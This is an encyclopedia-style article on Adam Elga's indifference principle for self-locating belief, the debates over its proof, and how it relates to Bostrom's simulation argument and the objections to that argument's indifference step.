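# Adam Elga's indifference principle and the simulation argument

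## Elga's principle: equal credence among indistinguishable observers

Under Adam Elga's indifference principle, someone who knows that the world contains several observers with experiences exactly like their own, such as a person and a perfect duplicate, should think they are equally likely to be any of them. Elga, a philosopher at Princeton, set out the principle in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004). Physicists and philosophers have since applied it to quantum mechanics, cosmology and the simulation argument. In that argument, published in 2003, Nick Bostrom concluded that we almost certainly live in a computer simulation unless almost no civilizations become able to simulate their ancestors or almost none with that ability choose to use it. Bostrom relied on a similar but wider principle, which also covers people whose experiences differ.

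### Beliefs about one's own place in the world

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone with credence 0.5 in rain tomorrow thinks rain and no rain equally likely. Most credences concern what the world is like, but some concern who one is, where one is, or what time it is. Beliefs of this second kind are called self-locating.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) illustrates the difference with an example from the philosopher David Lewis. Two gods inhabit one world and know every fact about it. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna; the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. Since they already know every fact about the world, the knowledge they lack must be of another kind.

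Lewis's remedy was the centered world. A possible world is a complete way for things to be, and a centered world is a possible world together with a designated individual and time in it, like a map with a "you are here" arrow. Each god divides his credence between two centered worlds that share the same possible world but designate different gods.

In Elga's story, Dr. Evil is in the same position. He is in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, about to destroy the Earth, when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never misleads anyone. The force has created a duplicate of Dr. Evil, called Dup, in a replica of the battlestation. Dup's experiences always match Dr. Evil's, and both are now reading the message. The force will torture Dup unless he surrenders within ten minutes.

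Dr. Evil does not care about Dup, so he could ignore the threat if he could stay certain that he is Dr. Evil. Elga argues that he cannot stay certain. Both readers remember growing up as a young evil mastermind, and each knows that one of them is wrong to think those memories are his own. Dr. Evil may still trust the memories as an accurate record of Dr. Evil's life, but not as evidence that he is the one who lived it, so he ought to surrender.

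A plainer case, which Elga takes from Robert Stalnaker, involves time instead of identity. O'Leary spends the night in the locked trunk of his car. He knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that by 2:00 he will have forgotten the earlier awakening. At 1:00 he wakes and remembers no previous awakening. This is no evidence that it is 1:00, because he knew in advance that he would remember none at 2:00 either. Elga compares him to someone who forgets any tickling within five minutes, and for whom having no memory of a recent tickling is no evidence that none took place.

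### The two conditions

These cases make uncertainty plausible without yet fixing a number. For that Elga defines a relation between centered worlds. Two centered worlds are "similar" if and only if they meet both of these conditions:

- They belong to the same possible world, so that they differ at most in the designated individual or the designated time.
- They represent subjectively indistinguishable predicaments. The designated individuals have the same apparent memories and are having experiences that feel just the same.

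Elga's principle is that "similar centered worlds deserve equal credence." O'Leary should have credence 0.5 that it is 1:00, and Dr. Evil should have credence 0.5 that he is Dr. Evil. With 99 duplicates instead of one, that credence would fall to 0.01.

Without the same-world condition, Elga's principle would give equal credence to all indistinguishable predicaments, in whatever possible worlds they occur. Elga calls this stronger principle absurd. In some possible world, a brain in a vat has exactly your present experiences, and under the stronger principle, you should think yourself as likely to be that brain as to be the person you take yourself to be. Elga's principle doesn't imply this, because the brain belongs to a different possible world, and you may have good reasons to think that world less likely to be the actual one.

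The Sleeping Beauty problem shows the same limit. Experimenters wake Beauty once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory in between. All three possible awakenings feel alike. As *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) stresses in a review of such reasoning, Elga's principle gives equal credence only to the two tails awakenings, which share a world. How much credence the heads awakening gets relative to them depends on the coin's bias.

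However, the skeptical possibility becomes hard to dismiss once the duplicates are in one's own world. In a story Elga borrows from Hartry Field, a maintenance man dusting brains in vats notices that their experiences come from a program labeled "maintenance man dusts brains in vats". If he is confident that many of the brains are in exactly his state, the principle requires him to be confident that he is one of them. Elga also admits he is uncomfortable with the implication that Dr. Evil could protect himself in advance by filling his battlestation with hundreds of matching brains and arranging to torture any that surrendered. The force could respond by creating thousands of brains, and Dr. Evil could then create millions.

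The exact wording of the principle needs some repair. Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, describes a scientist, Leslie, who is in O'Leary's position and also does not know the precise half-life of a new element. A centered world specifies everything, including the half-life. Because there are uncountably many candidate values, Leslie gives each complete predicament credence zero. These credences are equal, so she obeys the principle even if she is certain, for no reason, that this is her second awakening. Weatherson first proposes a conditional version, on which one's credence in each of two similar predicaments should be 0.5, given that one is in one of them. A further version extends this to ordinary descriptions such as "this is the first awakening".

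The principle's reliance on indistinguishability also causes a problem. Weatherson imagines a thousand duplicates in a thousand rooms whose colors change gradually around the color circle. Neighboring rooms look the same, so a chain of equal credences would require someone in a plainly green room to take seriously the possibility of being in the red one. Requiring that two similar predicaments also be indistinguishable from all the same others is enough to fix this. Weatherson doesn't consider either problem a refutation of the principle.

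### The proof

Elga tries to derive the principle rather than rest it on symmetry alone. He starts with a case he calls Duplication. Researchers copy Al and his surroundings while he sleeps, and the next morning Al and the duplicate wake in indistinguishable states. Al knows the plan beforehand. Elga asks how confident Al should be, on waking, that he is Al rather than the duplicate.

Elga adds a coin toss to Duplication. In the new case, Toss-and-Duplication, the researchers toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads and duplicate Al however it lands. Since the toss doesn't affect the copying, Al's credence about who he is should be the same as in Duplication. He could be in any of four predicaments, since the coin may land heads or tails and he may be Al or the duplicate. Elga makes three claims about Al's credences.

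1. His credence in heads is 0.1. Al knew the chance before he slept, and waking has taught him nothing about the toss.
2. His credence in heads, given that he is Al, is 0.1. The coin is irrelevant to who he is.
3. His credence in heads is also 0.1 given the following odd piece of information: either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

By premise 2, heads has a tenth of the credence that Al gives to being Al, so "tails and Al" has nine times the credence of "heads and Al". By premise 3, "tails and duplicate" also has nine times the credence of "heads and Al", so the two tails predicaments have equal credence. Tails has a credence of 0.9 by premise 1, so each of them gets 0.45. "Heads and Al" gets a ninth of that, 0.05, and "heads and duplicate" gets the remaining 0.05 of the credence in heads.

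| | I am Al | I am the duplicate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Tails | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

In an appendix, Elga extends the result to people who are also unsure about many other things. He picks two similar predicaments and applies the same reasoning to Al's credences conditional on being in one of them.

The argument depends on premise 3, which Elga calls controversial. He defends it with another case, Coma. The researchers toss the coin and copy Al as before, but they let only one of the two wake and put the other into a coma. Al wakes if the coin lands heads, and the duplicate wakes if it lands tails. Whoever wakes can assert exactly the odd piece of information in premise 3. So if the right credence in heads on waking in Coma is 0.1, premise 3 is true.

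Elga offers an intermediate case, Delayed Coma, for readers who may doubt that waking in Coma is equivalent to learning that information in Toss-and-Duplication. In Delayed Coma, both people wake, and five minutes later the researchers put one of them into a coma. Anyone still awake after that has learned the information in the ordinary way. Shortening the delay to thirty seconds should not matter, and shortening it to nothing produces Coma.

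Elga argues that when Al wakes, his credence in heads should be 0.1, because he went to sleep knowing that the chance of heads was 10% and has the same information about the toss now. A natural objection is that he also remembers Al's childhood. If he can trust those memories, he is Al, so the coin landed heads. Elga replies that Al would then be entitled to wake up and announce with relief, "I made it!" But the duplicate would wake with the same memories and the same relief. In a thousand runs of the experiment, about 900 of the people who woke would be duplicates, and all of them would be wrong to think they were Al. Elga also rejects the compromise that the memories should raise the credence slightly above 10%.

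### Is the proof circular?

In *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021) accept the principle but reject Elga's proof of it. They argue that Al's information about the coin changes when he wakes in Coma. He no longer knows that he is Al, but he now knows that he is Al if and only if the coin landed heads. The effect on his credence in heads depends on how likely he already thought it was that he was Al.

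Let *a* be Al's credence, on waking in Toss-and-Duplication, that he is Al. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising credences on new information, then gives his credence in heads in Coma:

0.1*a* / (0.1*a* + 0.9(1 − *a*))

The formula gives 0.1, the value Elga wants, only when *a* is exactly 0.5, which is what he set out to prove. If *a* is 0.9, for example, it gives 0.5. When Azhar and colleagues replace premise 3 with this formula and rerun the derivation, they get back whatever value of *a* Al started with.

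The algebra is correct. Given premises 1 and 2, premise 3 is equivalent to the even split. This equivalence does not settle whether the proof is circular, because the premises of any valid argument jointly contain its conclusion. Circularity depends on whether someone could have grounds for 0.1 in Coma without already believing in the even split. In an email exchange that Azhar and colleagues report, Elga answered that premise 3 could stand undefended, as a premise that is appealing in its own right. Azhar and colleagues agreed that this would remove the circularity, but said they do not find the premise appealing in that way.

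An Al who sets *a* at 0.9 can foresee that whoever wakes in Coma will have credence 0.5 in heads, whichever way the coin falls, even though the chance of heads is 10% and someone was bound to wake in that state. Someone with no view about duplicates can still find this objectionable. But it is not a contradiction, and Azhar and colleagues are right that such an Al breaks no law of probability. Elga's proof therefore replaces a hard question about identity with one about a coin toss, on which many people have firmer judgments. It achieves less than Sean Carroll and Charles Sebens claimed when they wrote that Elga had derived indifference from "seemingly innocuous principles of rational reasoning".

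### Equal numbers or equal ranges

Weatherson attacks the same step for a different reason, arguing that Elga treats uncertainty as if it were risk. A roulette player faces risk, because he does not know where the ball will land but has good reason to give each of the 37 slots the same probability. Nobody has comparable grounds for a precise probability that there will be a nuclear attack on an American city this century, so Weatherson counts that as uncertainty. He represents uncertainty by an imprecise credence, which is a range of probabilities instead of a single number.

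Symmetry between Al and his duplicate then requires only that the two hypotheses get the same range. Both could get exactly 0.5, a range of 0.4 to 0.6, or a range of 0 to 1, but only the first satisfies Elga's principle. If Al's credence in being Al runs from 0.4 to 0.6, the formula above gives him a range of roughly 0.07 to 0.14 for heads when he wakes in Coma.

According to Weatherson, Elga's argument that Al has no reason to change his credence in heads does not rule this out, because having no reason to change a credence is not itself a reason to keep it. He supports the point with an example about a horse race. Mack rolls a fair die and bets on the horse with that number. Jane, who knows nothing about the six horses, has credence 1/6 that the die landed on 2. Then she hears Mack celebrating next door. She now knows that the die landed on 2 if and only if horse 2 won, so her once precise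 credence about the die becomes as vague as her opinion about whether horse 2 won. Weatherson argues that Al's credence in heads becomes vague in the same way once it is tied to the question of who he is.

Weatherson has two further replies. First, Al will wake to some stray thought or sensation that he could not have predicted, and he does not know that it is unrelated to whether he is Al. Second, Al may be unsure whether evidence depends partly on one's surroundings, and if so, he cannot be sure that his own evidence leaves his credence about the coin unchanged. These replies are weaker, because in the case as Elga describes it both people would have the same stray thought, and the second reply will persuade only those who take that view of evidence seriously.

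The horse race is more troublesome, but it doesn't match Al's case exactly. Jane doesn't know about real differences between the horses, in form and fitness, which might favor one over another if she knew them. It is difficult to think of anything comparable that Al is missing. Builes (2024) defends indifference on that basis in *Center Indifference and Skepticism*. His principle, Center Indifference, is close to Weatherson's conditional repair, except that it covers all predicaments in one world that are compatible with a person's evidence, whatever the correct theory of evidence turns out to be.

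Builes imagines two duplicates in two indistinguishable rooms. A credence of 0.281 in being in the first room would be consistent, but only 0.5 seems non-arbitrary. We often prefer one hypothesis to another because it is simpler or explains more. But the hypotheses "I am in the first room" and "I am in the second room" agree on every fact about the world, including that someone occupies each room, so neither is simpler or explains more. The argument does not support the claim Elga calls absurd, because different possible worlds can differ in simplicity and explanatory power.

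Builes also points out that unequal credences lead to a peculiar disagreement. Suppose the person in the second room is about to be tortured, and you are more confident than not that you are in the first. Your duplicate has the same evidence and reasons, so is just as confident of being safe. Each of you must then think the other is probably mistaken. Dividing credence equally between the two rooms avoids this disagreement.

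Against imprecise credences, Builes asks which range one should choose. A range of 0.317 to 0.753 looks as arbitrary as 0.281 did. The least arbitrary choice is the whole interval from 0 to 1, but on the usual reading a person with that credence is not more confident that two and two make four than that they are in the first room. That is a real cost. It falls on the widest range, though, and Weatherson needs only the weaker claim that symmetry does not select a single number. (He also objects that the principle breaks down with infinitely many copies, and Builes is willing to restrict it to finite cases.)

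### Does reason fix these credences at all?

In *Against Self-Location*, Emily Adlam (2024) accepts that nothing could favor one duplicate over another but draws the opposite conclusion. Adlam distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty that both sound like "where am I?" Someone who wakes without a clock is unsure of the time, but a physical process determined how long they slept, and different answers correspond to different possible worlds. Adlam calls this superficially self-locating uncertainty. Dr. Evil's uncertainty is purely self-locating, because both bodies exist in the same world and no process placed him in one rather than the other.

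According to Adlam, this removes the usual grounds for equal probabilities. We give each side of a die the same probability because we think the throw favors none of them, and we would revise those probabilities if the die proved to be loaded. Duplicates involve no comparable random process. One could count by minds, as Elga and Builes do, or by kilograms of body mass, and no experiment could show which was right. Builes notes that his principle specifies what to count, but Adlam holds that specifying it does not justify it. The forced disagreement between duplicates is a sign of irrationality only if one already assumes that there is a single correct credence for them to share.

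Betting does not settle the matter either. Adlam imagines five copies of a sleeper, assigned the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 and fed in proportion, so that they wake a year later at different weights. Each must bet on her own number before learning her weight. If they want to maximize the five copies' total winnings, they should all bet on 1, but if they care more about the heavier copies, they should bet on 10. Adlam concludes that a pure self-locating credence acts in practice as a "caring measure", reflecting how much one values each copy's winnings.

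Elga's thought experiment on Carroll's podcast *Mindscape* supports the opposite view. A traveler steps into a teletransporter that will create one copy of her on a ship where something pleasant will happen and a hundred copies on other ships where something unpleasant will. Does she sweat as she would before a 50% chance of something bad, or before a 99% chance? Most people will lean toward 99%. Adlam could reply that the sweating reflects how much the traveler cares about each copy, and the example alone does not rule that out.

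Adlam objects to the proof's link between Elga's cases, which both Weatherson and Azhar and colleagues accept. In Coma only one person wakes, so the uncertainty is superficial, and there may well be a correct credence in heads. In Toss-and-Duplication the uncertainty is partly pure. If Al can rationally divide his credence between the two identities as he likes, then the conditional credence in premise 3 has no fixed value, and one cannot be taken from Coma.

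This blocks the proof, but Delayed Coma shows that it conflicts with ordinary updating. Suppose that four minutes after waking, Al has credence 0.9 that he is Al, and a minute later he learns that he is the one who stays awake. Ordinary updating would take his credence in heads to 0.5. If the correct credence in Coma is 0.1, Adlam must say that Al should adopt 0.1 directly, and that a conditional credence is no guide here to what one should think on learning the condition. Adlam accepts this and holds that the usual interpretation of conditional probability fails when we move from pure to superficial cases. Readers who are more confident in that interpretation than in any claim about duplicates will side with Elga. Adlam's view still permits the even split but does not require it.

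The disagreement is still open. *Against Many Worlds* (2026), a paper on probability in quantum mechanics, takes a position close to Adlam's. It concludes that it is doubtful whether any principle constrains credences before one has specified an epistemic goal, and it extends this doubt to the simulation hypothesis. Elga has become more guarded. In *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability* (2025), a paper on conscious beings that form by random fluctuation, he refers readers to Builes for an "improved formulation" of the principle and describes such principles as contested. He works out what would follow if the principle were true and if it were false, without deciding which it is.

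## From duplicates to simulated people

Elga's paper comes closest to the idea of a simulation in the story of Field's maintenance man, who has reason to suspect that he is one of the brains he is dusting. Elga uses the story to separate two kinds of skeptical hypothesis. In the ordinary kind, your senses have misled you about what the world contains. For example, perhaps nothing exists except one deluded brain in a vat. Your experience cannot rule this out, but Elga thinks it reasonable to give it very little credence. He calls this a default bias against such hypotheses.

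The maintenance man's worry is different because it concerns only his own place in the scene. He believes that a man is dusting a row of vats, and this would still be true if he were one of the brains. Elga's principle allows no bias against such a self-locating hypothesis, however odd it may seem to be a brain in a vat. He must give as much credence to being each brain in his exact state as to being the man with the duster.

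Without such a bias, only the number of brains matters. This drives the contest between Dr. Evil and the Philosophy Defense Force that made Elga uneasy, which he calls a "brain race", a term he owes to Stephanie Lewis. A referee objected that Dr. Evil believes in the brains he installed only because he remembers installing them, and that if he trusts this memory, he should also trust that he is the man who did it. Elga replies, as he does about Dr. Evil's childhood memories, that the memory shows what Dr. Evil did but not who is remembering it.

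Our position differs from the maintenance man's because he knows that the vats exist, while we know of no simulations of people. The claim that there are many of them is about what the world contains, so the ordinary bias applies to it until someone gives us a reason to take it seriously. Bostrom tries to give one. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) explains that he assumes the world is roughly as we believe it to be and then argues from what we know about technology, whereas brain-in-a-vat arguments begin from doubt.

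### Bostrom's argument

The first premise is substrate-independence, the view that conscious experience does not require biological tissue. Bostrom (2001), in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, assumes this, but he needs only the more modest claim that a computer would be conscious if it reproduced the workings of a human brain in fine detail, for example neuron by neuron.

His second premise concerns computing power. Bostrom estimates the power of a human brain at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second, and that of a computer with the mass of a large planet at about 10⁴². A technologically mature civilization, which he calls "posthuman", could build many such computers. An ancestor-simulation is a simulation of the whole mental history of humankind, detailed enough for the simulated people to be conscious. Assuming 100 billion people who live for 50 years each, he estimates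 that running one would take 10³² to 10³⁵ operations.

That figure is about a hundred times too low, partly because Bostrom counts 3 million seconds in a year instead of 30 million. The error makes little difference to the argument, because even at about 10³⁷ operations per simulation, the high end of the corrected range, one planet-sized computer could run a million ancestor-simulations in around 15 seconds. The simulators could also compute only part of the universe, leaving out the fine structure of the Earth's interior and working out what an electron microscope shows only when someone was about to look.

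The next step is to calculate what fraction of people with human-type experiences are simulated. Let *p* be the fraction of civilizations at our level that reach maturity, *q* the fraction of those that run ancestor-simulations, and *n* the average number that each of these runs. For every unsimulated history there are then, on average, *pqn* simulated ones. If every history contains the same number of people, the simulated fraction is:

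*pqn* / (*pqn* + 1)

Suppose 1% of civilizations mature, 1% of those run ancestor-simulations, and each of these runs a million. Then *pqn* is 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000, or 100, and the simulated fraction is 100/101. The table shows how this fraction changes with the inputs.

| Civilizations that mature | Mature civilizations that simulate | Simulations run by each | Simulated fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
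| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 | 100/101 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 1/2 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 | 1/101 |

Bostrom thinks that *n* would be enormous, since the simulations would cost a mature civilization so little. In that case the simulated fraction can be low only if *p* or *q* is tiny. At least one of three propositions must therefore be true:

1. Almost all civilizations at our level die out before they reach technological maturity.
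2. Almost no mature civilizations run ancestor-simulations.
3. Almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations.

A general lack of interest in running simulations would not be enough to make the second proposition true, because even a few wealthy individuals in a mature civilization could produce huge numbers of them if they wanted to and were free to do so. Bostrom considers the possibility that advanced civilizations come to regard ancestor-simulations as immoral because of the suffering in them, but points out that they would also need an effective way to enforce a ban.

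Bostrom endorses the three-way disjunction, not the third proposition by itself. In the FAQ, he gives the simulation hypothesis "substantial probability", but he generally declines to put a number on it.

Critics have raised an objection much like the referee's objection to Elga. Our evidence about computers comes from the world we see, and if that world is simulated, we may have learned nothing about the computers outside it. Bostrom answers that if we do not live in a simulation, the evidence is sound and the argument works, and if we do, the third proposition is true. But our living in a simulation does not establish the third proposition if that proposition is about the fraction of people who are simulated, because we could be living in the only simulation there is.

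### The bland indifference principle

The formula and the third proposition are about the fraction of people who are simulated. To draw a conclusion about you in particular, Bostrom uses what he calls the bland indifference principle. If a fraction *x* of all observers with human-type experiences are simulated, and you have no evidence about which group you belong to, your credence that you are simulated should be *x*. For example, if 100 out of every 101 such observers are simulated, you should be about 99% confident that you are simulated.

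The fraction includes everyone who will ever live. This matters for a common reply to Bostrom, that perhaps we belong to an early generation and the simulations have yet to be built. Bostrom, who discussed this reply at length with the podcaster Joe Rogan in 2019, agrees that it is possible but asks how likely it is. Neither simulated nor unsimulated people can tell which generation they are in. If they all guess that they came before the simulations, almost all of them will be wrong. Elga's defense of his answer in Coma has a similar form.

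In the 2003 paper Bostrom distinguishes two cases. In the first, all the minds have exactly the same experiences as yours. In the second, they are all typical human minds but have different experiences. He holds that the principle applies to both, and he supports the second claim with an analogy. Suppose that 30% of people carry a certain sequence in their junk DNA, the part of the genome with no known function, and that nobody knows of any correlation between the sequence and anything else about a person. If you have never had a genetic test, your credence that you carry it should be 30%. That holds even though the carriers have different experiences, because none of those differences is a clue to who carries the sequence. Bostrom argues that being simulated is like carrying the sequence, as long as we cannot predict any difference between the experiences of simulated people and those of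 everyone else.

In his simulation argument FAQ, Bostrom writes that it is less clear whether a principle of indifference also covers observers who are very different from one another. This is one reason he concentrates on ancestor-simulations, whose inhabitants would resemble the simulators' own forebears, rather than simulations of invented worlds.

### A correction to the formula

In *A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (2011), Bostrom and the mathematician Marcin Kulczycki pointed out a mistake that had gone unnoticed for years. The formula goes wrong if the civilizations that run simulations have smaller populations before maturity than the others do. Ancestor-simulations cover only the period before maturity, so a civilization that matures quickly has few ancestors to simulate.

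Imagine just two civilizations. The first never matures, and 900 billion people live and die in it. In the second, 100 billion people live before it matures, and their descendants then simulate that history ten times. There are 1,000 billion simulated people and 1,000 billion unsimulated ones, so the simulated fraction is 1/2. But the formula gives 5/6, because half of the civilizations mature and those that do run ten simulations on average.

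With more lopsided numbers, all three propositions can be false together. Suppose 99 civilizations mature and each simulates its history a thousand times. One other civilization never matures, but it has ten million times the population of any of the others. Then 99% of civilizations mature and all of those run simulations, yet about 99% of all people are unsimulated.

Bostrom and Kulczycki offer two repairs. The first adds the assumption that civilizations which run few or no simulations do not have astronomically larger populations than those which run many; their example of an astronomical difference is a factor of a million. About 100 billion people have lived on Earth so far. If the civilizations that run many simulations have about that many people before maturity, the others would have to average more than 100 million billion people for the assumption to fail. A steady population of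 20 billion would take some 100 million years to produce that many people, and Bostrom and Kulczycki think a species would have either matured or died out by then.

The assumption is plausible, but it makes the argument more demanding than it first appears. Wehr (2017), in *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments*, found that the proof in Bostrom and Kulczycki's appendix does not use the factor of a million that their text describes. He reworked the proof to include that factor, counting 99% as "almost all" and 1% as "almost no". The reworked proof guarantees the three-way disjunction only if a "significant number" of simulations means nearly a trillion.

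The trillion is 10,000 times a million times about a hundred. If one civilization in a hundred matures and one in a hundred of those simulates, each simulating civilization has to outweigh about 10,000 others. The factor of a million is there because each of the others may have a million times its population. The factor of about a hundred is there because the simulated people must still outnumber the unsimulated by 99 to 1.

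Running a trillion simulations would take one of Bostrom's planet-sized computers about six months at the high end of the corrected estimate of the computation required, so the number is feasible under his estimates of computing power. But the second proposition then becomes the claim that almost no mature civilizations run a trillion ancestor-simulations, which is much easier to believe than that almost none run a thousand.

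The second repair needs no assumption about total populations. We know roughly where we stand in our own history, for example that we live close to the start of the computer age, so we can count only the people who stand in a similar place in theirs. Bostrom and Kulczycki rank people by how close their births were to the creation of the first processor to run at one megahertz, and imagine someone whose rank is one billion. Each history contains at most one person of that rank, however large its population. If there are many more simulated histories than unsimulated ones, and enough of them contain a person of that rank, then most people of that rank are simulated.

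This repair also requires that we know nothing more specific showing that we are outside a simulation. Bostrom and Kulczycki give an example of such knowledge. Suppose we had learned that every simulating civilization starts its simulations within a year of building its first one-megahertz processor, and shuts down any simulated civilization that fails to do the same within a few years. We built such a processor decades ago and still have not built ancestor-simulations, which would then be evidence that nobody is simulating us.

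### Comparing the two principles

When everyone counted in Bostrom's rule is an exact duplicate of you, the rule follows from Elga's principle. Suppose a possible world contains ten people in precisely your state, nine of them simulated. Elga's principle divides your credence in that world evenly among the ten, so nine-tenths of it goes to your being simulated. The same is true of a second world with a thousand such people, 900 of them simulated. If you give the first world a credence of 0.7 and the second 0.3, your credence in being simulated is 0.63 + 0.27, or 0.9. Any other division between the two worlds gives the same answer, because the simulated fraction is nine-tenths in both.

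The same reasoning works for any fraction *x* and any collection of worlds in which that fraction of your duplicates is simulated, provided each world contains finitely many duplicates. So anyone who accepts Elga's principle must also accept the bland principle in the first of Bostrom's two cases.

However, neither principle determines how to divide credence between worlds with different fractions of simulated people. Suppose that in one world you have no duplicates, and in another you have 99 simulated ones. If you knew you were in the second world, your credence in being simulated should be 0.99. If you think the two worlds are equally likely, your overall credence is 0.495. Some philosophers would weight each world by the number of people in your state, which makes the second a hundred times as likely as the first and raises the figure to about 0.98. The Sleeping Beauty problem also raises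 the question of how to divide credence between such worlds, and Elga's principle doesn't answer it there either. Bostrom's rule avoids the question because it applies only once the fraction is given.

Elga's and Bostrom's principles differ in the second of Bostrom's cases. Suppose there are only two people, a farmer and a sailor, and you know that exactly one of them is simulated. You are having the farmer's experiences, so you know that you are the farmer. There are two possible worlds, one where the farmer is simulated and one where the sailor is. Each contains just one person in your state, so Elga's principle doesn't constrain how you divide your confidence between them. You could be 90% confident that you are simulated without violating it, whereas Bostrom's rule requires 50% if you have no evidence about which person is simulated.

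In this case Bostrom's rule constrains how credence is divided between possible worlds, and Elga was careful to avoid any general rule of that kind. The junk-DNA analogy has the same structure. You know who you are, but not whether you carry the sequence. An answer of 30% seems right because we treat ourselves as typical members of a population when we know of nothing relevant that sets us apart. This is ordinary statistical reasoning, and it is sensible for genes, but Elga's coin-toss proof does not support it because the proof concerns people who cannot tell themselves apart from their duplicates.

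The simulation argument depends on this wider rule. Bostrom's fraction counts everyone with human-type experiences, from Roman soldiers to people reading about simulations today, and hardly any of them are in exactly your state. According to Crooked Timber's *Philosophy in the Newspapers*, a blog post on the argument, human experience is so varied that you may well be the only person, simulated or not, with your experiences. If you are unsimulated and have no duplicates, then 100% of the people in your state are unsimulated, however many simulated people there are elsewhere. The second repair of 2011 narrows the count to people at a similar point in history, but they still differ from you in almost every detail of their lives.

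### How the two principles came to be linked

Bostrom and Elga were working on these questions at the same time. Bostrom had written his doctoral thesis on probability and self-locating belief, and for a couple of years he tried out a rough version of the simulation argument on colleagues at conferences. He found its final structure one evening on the way to the gym and during his workout, while he was a lecturer at Yale, and wrote it up straight afterwards. The first version is dated May 2001, and he revised it that November.

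The 2001 version covers the step from fractions to credences in a single sentence, which appeals to "a very weak form of the principle of indifference". A note refers readers to Bostrom's 2001 article on the doomsday argument and his book *Anthropic Bias* for stronger principles that imply this one. The note does not cite Elga, and the acknowledgments do not mention him. The version published in 2003 added the junk-DNA analogy.

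Elga presented his paper at two conferences in 2001. His preprint is dated August 2002, but he didn't deposit it in the PhilSci Archive until March 2003, and the paper appeared in a journal in 2004. Elga thanks Bostrom, so the two had evidently been in contact, but in the draft Elga never discusses the simulation argument or tries to extend the principle to people with different experiences.

Later philosophers connected Elga's principle to Bostrom's. *Simulation Expectation* (Thomas 2024) offers a new argument that we are probably simulated. It describes Bostrom's principle as the claim that different positions within one world are equally likely insofar as they are compatible with one's evidence, and cites Elga for arguments in its favor. The citation is fair for that claim, at least if one's evidence consists of one's experiences. But anyone who knows their own experiences in full has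 evidence that excludes being a Roman soldier. To count the soldier's position as one they might occupy, they must set most of that evidence aside as irrelevant to whether they are simulated. Thomas treats this irrelevance as a separate premise, and Elga's paper contains no argument for it.

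## Does the step hold when simulated people differ from us?

Brian Weatherson, who also questioned Elga's proof, wrote the Crooked Timber post on how varied human experience is. He starts from the fact that he isn't feeling cold, so he has no reason to count himself among the people who are, however many there may be. If he also leaves out everyone else he knows he is not, he will probably be the only one left, and he takes himself to be material.

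Weatherson seems to assume what he should prove when he relies on the belief that we are material. He answers that Bostrom, unlike a skeptic who doubts everything, claims to start from our ordinary beliefs. One of these is that we are material, so Weatherson may use it until someone gives him a reason to stop.

An obvious reply is that most differences between people are irrelevant. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thomas's paper describes details such as your breakfast or your sock color as almost entirely irrelevant to whether you are simulated. The junk-DNA analogy appeals to the same idea, which is surprisingly hard to turn into a rule.

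### The suman

Weatherson (2003), in *Are You a Sim?*, looks for the general rule behind Bostrom's rule. The natural candidate is that if a fraction *x* of people like you have some property, your credence that you have it should be *x*. This fails when you already know whether you have the property. Someone who loves spaghetti westerns should not start to doubt that they do on learning that few people love them. The rule could instead cover only properties that you don't know whether you have.

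Weatherson tests this version on Rat, who is much like us but perfectly rational. Last night Rat stubbed her toe while listening to bootleg recordings, watching baseball, drinking vodka, rocking in her chair and thinking about Bostrom's argument. Call anyone who has ever had an experience almost exactly like that a C. Rat knows she is a C, and hardly anyone else is. Weatherson then invents the word "suman" for a mixed group of people:

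| | C | Not a C |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | not a suman | suman |
| Unsimulated | suman | not a suman |

Rat doesn't know whether she is simulated, so she doesn't know whether she is a suman, and the rule covers both properties. Suppose she knows that more than 90% of people are simulated. Because Cs are so rare, the sumans are almost the same group as the simulated people, and they make up more than 85% of all people. The rule therefore gives Rat a credence above 0.9 that she is simulated and above 0.85 that she is a suman, so her credence that she is both must be above 0.9 + 0.85 − 1, or 0.75. Since anyone who is both is not a C, her credence that she is a C must be below 0.25, even though she knows she is one.

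Weatherson argues that no purely formal restriction on the rule will exclude "suman" and keep "simulated". Rat might seem to have a reason not to apply the rule to "suman", since being a C is plainly relevant to being a suman. But we can just as well take "suman" as the basic word and define a simulated person as a C who is not a suman, or a suman who is not a C. Being a C then looks relevant to being simulated too. Weatherson is adapting a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who called a thing "grue" if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been grue as well as green, yet we expect the next one to be green.

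In *The simulation argument*, a reply to Weatherson, Bostrom (2005) addresses the challenge from grue-like predicates. According to Birch (2012), in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, Bostrom agrees in that reply that his principle is reasonable only as a constraint on credences before one takes specific evidence into account. This removes the contradiction, because before Rat considers what happened last night, she can have a credence of about 0.9 in being simulated and about 0.9 in being a suman. Once she takes into account that she is a C, she is a suman only if she is unsimulated, so the two credences must add up to 1. If she thinks simulated people are just as likely as others to be Cs, her credence in being simulated will stay at 0.9 and her credence in being a suman will drop to 0.1.

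Weatherson had anticipated this reading, and he asks what entitles her to that assumption. He grants that we have no reason to think Cs are more common in one group than the other, but this doesn't give us a reason to think they are equally common, and Rat could say the same of sumans and everyone else. He also thinks Bostrom has Goodman's lesson backwards. Evidence usually bears on natural properties, such as being green, much more than on contrived ones. Bostrom needs Rat's experience as a whole to be irrelevant to whether she is human but highly relevant to whether she is a suman. Checking her experiences one at a time would not be enough, because facts that are irrelevant separately can be relevant together. For example, knowing the result of one coin toss doesn't help you tell whether two tosses matched, but knowing both results settles it.

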